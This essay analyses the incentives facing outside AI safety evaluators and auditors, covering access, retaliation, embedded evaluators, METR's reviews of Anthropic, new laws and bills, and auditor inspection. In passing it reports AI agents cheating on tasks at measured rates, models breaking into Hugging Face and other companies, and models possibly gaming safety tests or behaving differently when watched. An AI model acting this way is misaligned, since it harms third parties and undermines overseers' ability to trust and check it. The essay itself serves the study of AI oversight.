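An AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, training records or internal logs, and needs it again for the next model, whereas anyone who wants to crash-test a car can buy one. If a critical report makes the developer more likely to refuse, leniency also helps the evaluator keep its access. Suppose that continued access is worth $30 million to an evaluator because it attracts donors and skilled staff, and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth $6 million. Concern for its reputation would stop the evaluator from doing so if the softening would be exposed in one year, but not if exposure would take ten.

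Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's two new laws on AI auditing, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they hope the companies will invite them back (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

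The most direct evidence comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

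Even an evaluator with no interest in its own future might soften its language for fear that a harsh report would lead every developer to keep its next incident private, leaving the public less informed. This may be a better motive than self-interest, but it also biases reports toward leniency.

### Blurring reports to protect the monitor

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers a monitor who can see wrongdoing without effort or expense but fears the wrongdoer. The paper is about corrupt officials, but the players could equally be a regulator, a developer and an evaluator.

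1. The regulator commits to how often it will investigate after a complaint and how often it will investigate without one.
2. The developer decides whether to be unsafe, and threatens to retaliate against the evaluator if there is an investigation.
3. The evaluator sees whether the developer is unsafe and tells the regulator in confidence.
4. The regulator investigates or doesn't, and the developer, who sees only that, carries out its threat if there is an investigation.

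If the regulator investigates only after complaints, the developer knows from any investigation that the evaluator complained. The developer can then keep the evaluator silent with the threat of ruin, and never has to act on it. If the regulator sometimes investigates without a complaint, the evaluator can plausibly deny having made one. To keep the evaluator quiet, the developer then has to retaliate occasionally against an evaluator that said nothing, and retaliation also harms the developer.

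Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with an example in which wrongdoing raises the wrongdoer's payoff by 5 and an investigation lowers it by 10. Retaliating lowers his payoff by 20 times as much as it lowers the monitor's. If wrongdoing occurs, the monitor gains 4 from an investigation she asked for and 1 from one she didn't. Their formulas then give the following results.

| Investigates after a complaint | Investigates without a complaint | Result |
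|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5.2% of the time | The developer stays safe |
| 50% of the time | 1% of the time | The developer is unsafe and the evaluator stays silent |
| 100% of the time | 5.2% of the time | The developer is unsafe and the evaluator stays silent |

With unprompted investigations at 1%, the developer loses only about 0.9 on average by silencing the evaluator, far less than the 5 it gains. More surprisingly, in the bottom row the regulator makes things worse by taking every complaint seriously. An investigation is then such strong evidence of a complaint that a slightly milder threat silences the evaluator, and the developer's average loss falls just below 5.

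A regulator that received no complaints could not tell the case in the top row from those in the other two. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that, under any single policy, a given rate of complaints is consistent with any amount of wrongdoing. They cite eBay, where threats of retaliation made customer feedback almost uninformative, with 99.1% of it positive. They advise first giving monitors enough deniability that they start to complain, then raising both rates of investigation in proportion. The drawbacks are that some investigations fall on innocent parties and that deniability also protects monitors who make malicious complaints.

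The blurring can happen before the regulator sees a report. An evaluator might answer a questionnaire that randomly changes some "no problem" answers to "problem", so a leaked answer of "problem" wouldn't prove that the evaluator had reported one. This could work for confidential reports to a regulator, but not for signed public reports, which are how AI evaluators mostly communicate.

It may be more useful for protecting a developer's own staff, who often know things that would take an evaluator months to find. If evaluators privately interviewed a random sample of employees and also looked into some teams that nobody had mentioned, managers would find it harder to work out who had raised a concern.

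### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

Developers promised outside evaluators much deeper access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisors, Anthropic was free to withdraw the evaluators' access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

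Besides its conditions on ownership and payment, the researchers' public letter on independent evaluation asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, the same access as the company's own safety staff, and protection from retaliation. The letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups. This would help with access as well as accuracy, because a developer that excluded its harshest critic would still have other groups evaluating it.

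The two companies at first wanted more control than their public statements suggested. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

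Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since an embedded evaluator might later work for a competitor. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator depend on a single developer. An evaluator with access to several would be harmed less by losing access to one.

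In the weeks after Amodei's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees and told CNBC (2026) that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

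The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important, and whether dismissal was justified would depend on what the employee disclosed and whether there was a permitted way to disclose it. Neither side has said enough publicly to settle this. The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. If they believe talking to evaluators is dangerous, they will keep quiet, and OpenAI's evaluators will learn less even if the company never intended to discourage anyone. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

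Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions.
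- Evaluators in the third tier, so far METR, have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

METR's terms remove much of the direct control that worried critics. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction, even if it can't say what the missing passage contained. The first tier, which includes SecureBio, is more troubling because Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in the review that will decide how independent it can be later. Anthropic could remove this incentive by promoting evaluators after a fixed period, or by letting someone else decide when to promote them.

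### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical, which is evidence against the idea that fear of losing access makes evaluators timid. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that automate AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before.

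The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. They thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders could tell.

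Jurkovic and colleagues wrote this review under worse terms than METR had later. They worked only from the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The review is therefore evidence against the view that a veto will lead the developer to suppress criticism or the evaluator to avoid it.

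It is still only partial evidence, because the public sees only the reviews that developers don't veto and can't see what evaluators leave out. Anthropic also gains some credibility by allowing criticism, particularly when the reviewer agrees that the overall risk is low. A finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test. METR is unusually well placed to be frank, since it takes no fees, is well funded by donations, and would embarrass Anthropic if it quit. A smaller evaluator in the first tier has none of these advantages.

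METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was less comfortable for Anthropic. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In a companion report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both reports appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, the finding that progress was accelerating also supported Amodei's call to slow it down, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

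Redactions mattered more this time. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His argument is serious because publishing ways to speed up development could increase the risk METR was assessing.

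Secrecy of this kind weakens reputation even when the evaluator is honest. If outsiders can't see the evidence, they are less likely to discover a mistake, so q falls. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. She therefore argues that evidence about risk should be public, so that people don't have to rely on opaque judgment. Where the details are too dangerous to publish, a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's work. An evaluator that expected such a check would have to worry about exposure within months.

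In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes making embedded evaluation compulsory, as one of five principles for legislation. A legal right of access would address evaluators' dependence on the developer's permission more directly than any voluntary contract, because a developer could no longer punish a critical report by withdrawing access.

### Rankings that need no permission

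Some evaluators avoid depending on developers for access by testing only models that anyone can pay to use. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

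Reputation works better for a ranking like this than for a confidential review. Other testers can try similar scenarios on the same models within weeks, so a careless or biased result is likely to be exposed quickly. If q is 0.8 and exposure is almost immediate, a reputation worth $50 million deters gains of up to $40 million, compared with $5.2 million in the ten-year case.

Readers of a free ranking don't pay for the tests behind it, so the money has to come from elsewhere. Gray Swan sells security testing and protection for AI systems, so the tracker can work as advertising, much as Olson's trade unions produced a public good as a by-product of selling something else. Investors may also pay in the hope of later income. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, and it announced $40 million of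 new funding in August.

These sources of money also give the evaluator a stake in the results. A company that sells protection against misbehaving agents gains when agents look dangerous, and one that sells testing to developers might hesitate to rank a good customer last. Gray Swan also has a personal connection to OpenAI, whose model came first on the tracker. OpenAI announced in 2024 that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, was joining its board. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased, and a slight bias couldn't explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%, but it is a good reason for someone independent of both companies to repeat the tests.

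The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether developers will respond to it, but Amodei believes they respond to reputation in general. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He gives no figures, and he has a motive to believe that Anthropic's example changes the industry. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

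A developer might also respond by improving its score without improving its model. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the tests of good behaviour that companies report. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching. Gray Swan could keep changing its scenarios, but monthly scores would then be harder to compare. Outsiders also cannot rank a model that a developer uses only in-house, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

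Customers are the other group that could make developers care. A bank choosing an AI agent has good reason to avoid one that fakes its results half the time, because the false results would hurt the bank. It has much less reason to avoid an agent that does its work well but occasionally breaks into a hospital's servers. A ranking of agents on such break-ins would probably change little unless its readers included those who can penalise the developer, such as insurers or regulators.

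## Laws that require or license outside verification

A law can make developers pay for outside verification whether or not their customers care about it. It can also give verifiers a right to see models and records without the developer's permission, penalise verifiers for bad work, and let a government stop a model after a bad finding.

A legal requirement for outside verification doesn't by itself give the verifier a stake in accuracy. That depends on what else is in the law. Factories in Gujarat had a legal duty to buy audits from certified firms for more than a decade before the experiment there, and many auditors still made up their readings. Similarly, a developer that needs a certificate to stay in business can buy one from a careless verifier as easily as from a careful one.

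### Regulatory markets

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a "regulatory market", a system of licences meant to provide that reason.

1. The government decides what outcomes it will accept, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves open how to achieve them.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods are likely to produce those outcomes.
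3. Every developer must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients, monitors them, and can penalise those that break the rules.
5. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcomes, and can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients don't.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, which might help regulation keep up with a technology that few officials understand. The threat of losing their licence, and with it their whole business, is meant to keep them honest.

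Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes outside verification, proposes a milder version in which developers opt in to checks by private bodies, called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), in return for protection from some kinds of liability. As Scholl points out, IVOs also cannot impose penalties short of refusing certification. An IVO that found a moderate fault and couldn't persuade the developer to fix it would have to either overlook the fault or refuse certification and lose the client's fees.

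Scholl's main objection, that verifiers will compete on speed and leniency, applies to both versions. He notes that credit rating agencies had government certification too. The penalties for inflating ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas an agency that refused to inflate would have lost market share immediately. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl argues it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verification methods.

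Supporters of licensing reply that the government would judge verifiers by results. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The big rating agencies never seriously risked losing their official status. A credible threat of revocation would give verifiers more reason to be strict, even if they might lose some clients, because they would lose every client without a licence.

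This reply is convincing where failures are common. With self-driving cars, for example, a government could see within a year or two which regulator's cars crashed most. For rare disasters, revocation has the same weakness as reputation, because exposure is so unlikely. In the running example, a licence would have to be worth about $500 million to deter a cursory audit. But if the government repeats one audit in five and recognises cursory work half the time, it catches 10% of cursory audits, and with a one-year delay a licence worth $50 million is enough. So the best answer to Scholl is to inspect verifiers' work and revoke licences based on those inspections, instead of waiting for a disaster.

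Inspection would also weaken his point about random assignment, because the assigning body could give more work to verifiers whose findings inspections had confirmed. Verifiers would then still compete, but on accuracy.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, compare licensed verifiers with the current arrangement, in which developers evaluate their own models, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before Anthropic noticed, and it found out only because it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Even a mediocre verifier might have noticed sooner. Scholl would answer that a mediocre verifier also issues certificates, and that people who trust them may take fewer precautions. Freedman and Hadfield are probably right about incidents that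 leave clear traces in a company's logs, because finding them takes diligence but not much judgement. Scholl's worry is more serious for claims that a model is safe, where a lenient verifier has more room to reach the answer its client wants.

### The laws and bills as they stand

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires outside verification of advanced AI models. California has two new laws on the subject, the European Union has its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Of the three major proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act relies most on private verifiers. The table uses the version of that bill introduced in July.

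| | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | Access | Who checks the verifier | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | A state agency | The developer gets the report; neither law makes it act |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer; the European Commission can also appoint experts | The developer, for evaluators it hires | Enough to do the tests; the Commission can demand source code | Nobody licenses or inspects evaluators | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
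| White House accord | Not stated, so in practice the developer | Not stated, so in practice the developer | Not stated | Nobody outside the company | A committee of the company's board should ensure repairs |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Unredacted information | A Commerce Department official | Emergency restrictions if catastrophe is imminent |

### California

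Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September. GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs and how to suspend them for failings such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and changes to its funding, but doesn't have to report its findings.

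Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The law encourages them to do so mainly by requiring courts to treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, in damages claims. Legislators had considered stronger measures. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft of the bill that included a state commission on AI standards. Another Assembly analysis records that legislators dropped compulsory independent audits from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, in response to opposition.

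The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a registry of auditors. From 2029, only those registered may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list the gaps in their evidence and access, which would help a reader judge the audit, but they have to give the report only to the company. The state agency may investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry, and refer cases to the attorney general. It has no duty to inspect auditors' work, so an auditor who misses a fault that nobody else notices is unlikely to be penalized.

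An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a developer until 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer right after finishing a favourable report.

Registration might also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors shared that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000, which would be negligible for Accenture but significant for a small nonprofit.

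On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to speed up the two laws and consult experts on whether to go further and require IVOs on site at frontier developers, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The resulting report came out on 18 November, with Hadfield among its four expert advisers. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

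The report also recommends revocable licences and suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assignment by the state would remove much of that pressure, and of all these plans it comes closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat.

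A less promising recommendation is a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. At 10%, choosing a careful audit that cost $4.5 million more than a cursory one would add $450,000 to the surcharge. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without making careful audits more expensive, and some of that money could pay for inspecting the verifiers.

None of these recommendations is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Illinois already has a firmer requirement. Its law introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

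### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, which does require outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

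A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard. Signatories send the evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office, or explain why they used no outside evaluators.

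The Commission's own powers are much stronger. It can demand access to a model, restrict or recall it, and appoint independent experts to examine it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe $1.5 billion. A bad finding can therefore be expensive for the developer, but an evaluator that misses a danger faces no comparable penalty.

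### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, describes four layers of control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

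President Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A developer could comply by hiring a lenient firm for a short review and never publishing the result.

It has nevertheless had some effect. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor, agree on access and settle what it can publish. A company that hasn't already started looking will probably take whichever auditor is available.

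Politics could also affect which evaluator a developer chooses. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A developer that wanted to avoid the most thorough evaluators could cite these doubts as its reason.

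### The proposals in Congress

All three major bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive.

The strictest duties in the bill's July version apply only to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X that criticizes the bill. These developers must retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their published safety plans would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when they use a model internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to a section-by-section summary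 from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. At that rate, a developer that went a year without a verifier could owe $365 million, far more than the verifier would cost.

The bill is weaker on what happens after a bad finding. Fathom supports it but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. Under the July version, a verifier might report that a developer's monitoring of its agents was poor, and the developer might do nothing because nobody could call the danger imminent. Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how much risk the verifier considers acceptable. Developers would have good reason to look for a lenient verifier.

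Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under either bill, developers could not shop for a lenient verifier, because the government would decide whether to approve the model or send its own staff to evaluate it. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, and the regulator could insist on access before approving a model. Congress and the courts would have to check their work, but neither is well equipped to notice when an evaluator has skimmed the logs.

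Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would be useful because an evaluator that stayed silent about such a risk to protect its access would be breaking the law. But the government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts observes that no reported incident has done damage on that scale. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

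### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the work of financial auditors, whom companies still choose and pay themselves. Most of these schemes do not provide comparable inspection of AI verifiers.

A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, whose budget was about $400 million in 2025. Listed companies pay most of it, in proportion to their market value, and a company can't reduce its contribution by complaining about a strict inspector. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, usually the riskier ones, and check whether the auditors collected enough evidence to support their opinions. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but it doesn't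 publish criticisms of a firm's general quality controls if the firm corrects them within a year. It can also fine auditors or bar them from the work.

There is reasonable evidence that inspection makes auditors more careful. Some foreign governments refused to admit PCAOB inspectors, and the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux used this in 2016 to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors who were not. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the effect of backchecks in Gujarat.

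The rest of the record is mixed. The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% of those it inspected in 2024. These figures overstate how common poor work is because inspectors concentrate on risky audits, but they are still high for a profession that had been under inspection for two decades.

Inspections also depend on secrecy. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from PCAOB staff, some of whom it had hired. It then revised its paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating by its staff on training exams. An AI verifier that learned in advance which of its audits a second team would repeat could do careful work only on those.

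Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho proposed a similar oversight board for AI auditors in 2022. The FRONTIER Act would give much of this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would license IVOs, regulate their conflicts of interest and funding, and decide when they must correct their work or lose their licences. But the bill provides little for the office that would do this, as a critic on the forum LessWrong complains in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, study the verifiers' capacity and independence every year. These studies could reveal weaknesses in the market, but they wouldn't show whether a particular audit was careless.

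*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the administration might also create a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Such a body could hire technical staff faster than a government department, but it would need protection from the companies that funded it, for the same reasons as a pooled audit fund.

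An AI oversight board could afford to repeat some audits from scratch rather than only read paperwork. If the accord's six signatories each had five audits a year at $5 million per audit, repeating one in five would cost $30 million. Each company's share would be $5 million, or 0.1% of the revenue at which the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties begin. Staff would be harder to find, since the people best able to repeat an audit mostly work for the verifiers or the developers. The board could hire one verifier to repeat another's work, but with so few verifiers, each would know that a firm it criticised one year might check its work the next.

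### Doing the minimum

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. He thinks assessors can then also lose the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, worries that companies will test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

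They may both be right, but about different developers. A developer that volunteers for an audit usually wants to persuade somebody, so it has a reason to pick a trusted verifier, while one that is forced into an audit does not. A mandate could therefore lower average audit quality while bringing more developers under some scrutiny. For a shared risk, the wider coverage probably matters more, because the most reckless developer is the least likely to volunteer and can harm thousands of outsiders by itself.

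The loss would be larger if careful developers also retreated to the legal minimum. That minimum may be low, because nobody yet knows how to write a good one. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says that frontier evaluations lack technical standards and that assessors' results are hard to compare. It therefore argues that developers should have the flexibility to engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful. This would suit its members, but the lack of standards is a real problem. A law has to require something that an official can check, such as a list of tests or a number of days, and a developer can meet that requirement without learning anything about its model's worst faults. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says Anthropic favoured transparency rules over binding ones in 2023 and 2024 partly for this reason. He now supports compulsory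 testing by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.

A law could require a minimum set of standard tests and also reserve part of every audit, perhaps a third of the time, for whatever the verifier thinks most worrying. Neither the developer nor the regulator could then predict the whole audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. If verifiers did so, it would be easy to spot one that spent the reserved time repeating the standard tests.

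Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, may provide some evidence on how much a mandate lowers standards. A developer that also invites voluntary reviews will then have both kinds of review on the same models. If the voluntary reviewers keep finding serious weaknesses that the compliance auditors missed, O'Shaughnessy's concern will look justified. If developers stop inviting voluntary reviewers because they already have a certificate, the mandate may have weakened oversight of those developers.

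## Liability and insurance as ways to give an outsider a share of the loss

In the running example, the $5 million testing programme is worth funding only for a party that bears at least 5% of the $10 billion loss. Outsiders rarely bear that much, but a law or contract can make them. Suppose a court could order a cloud provider to pay $500 million if a customer's agents broke into hospitals, or an insurer had promised to pay that sum on the developer's behalf. Either company would have as much reason to test the agents as a bank that stood to lose $500 million.

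### Liability for gatekeepers

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant can refuse to approve false accounts, and a lawyer can refuse to draw up the documents for a fraud. A gatekeeper is neither the main wrongdoer nor the main beneficiary. The law makes gatekeepers liable because they are already close to the wrongdoer and often see more than the police do.

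Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability suited cases where ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer, gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse to help, they can reliably stop the misconduct even if the wrongdoer looks elsewhere, and the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. A fraudster who needs only one compliant accountant can defeat the strategy if there are many to choose from.

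The size of the liability also affects which customers a provider will accept. Suppose a cloud provider earns $100 million from a developer and would owe $2 billion if the developer's agents caused a disaster. The provider does best to refuse the developer if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 5%. If it would owe $20 billion, that threshold falls to 0.5%, and it would turn away many harmless customers. *Beware of the Watchdog*, a paper on the ethics of gatekeeper liability, raises a similar concern about which clients accounting firms accept. The clients that careful firms turn away may be the ones that most need a careful auditor.

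According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), holding gatekeepers liable is justified only if adding their liability to the direct liability of companies and individuals deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and this is very hard to show. The case is somewhat easier to make for catastrophic AI risks, because no developer could pay for the whole harm, so its own liability will deter too little.

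### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Training and running advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that the companies that rent out these chips should secure their data centres, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. Few such companies exist, so a developer refused by one would have trouble finding another.

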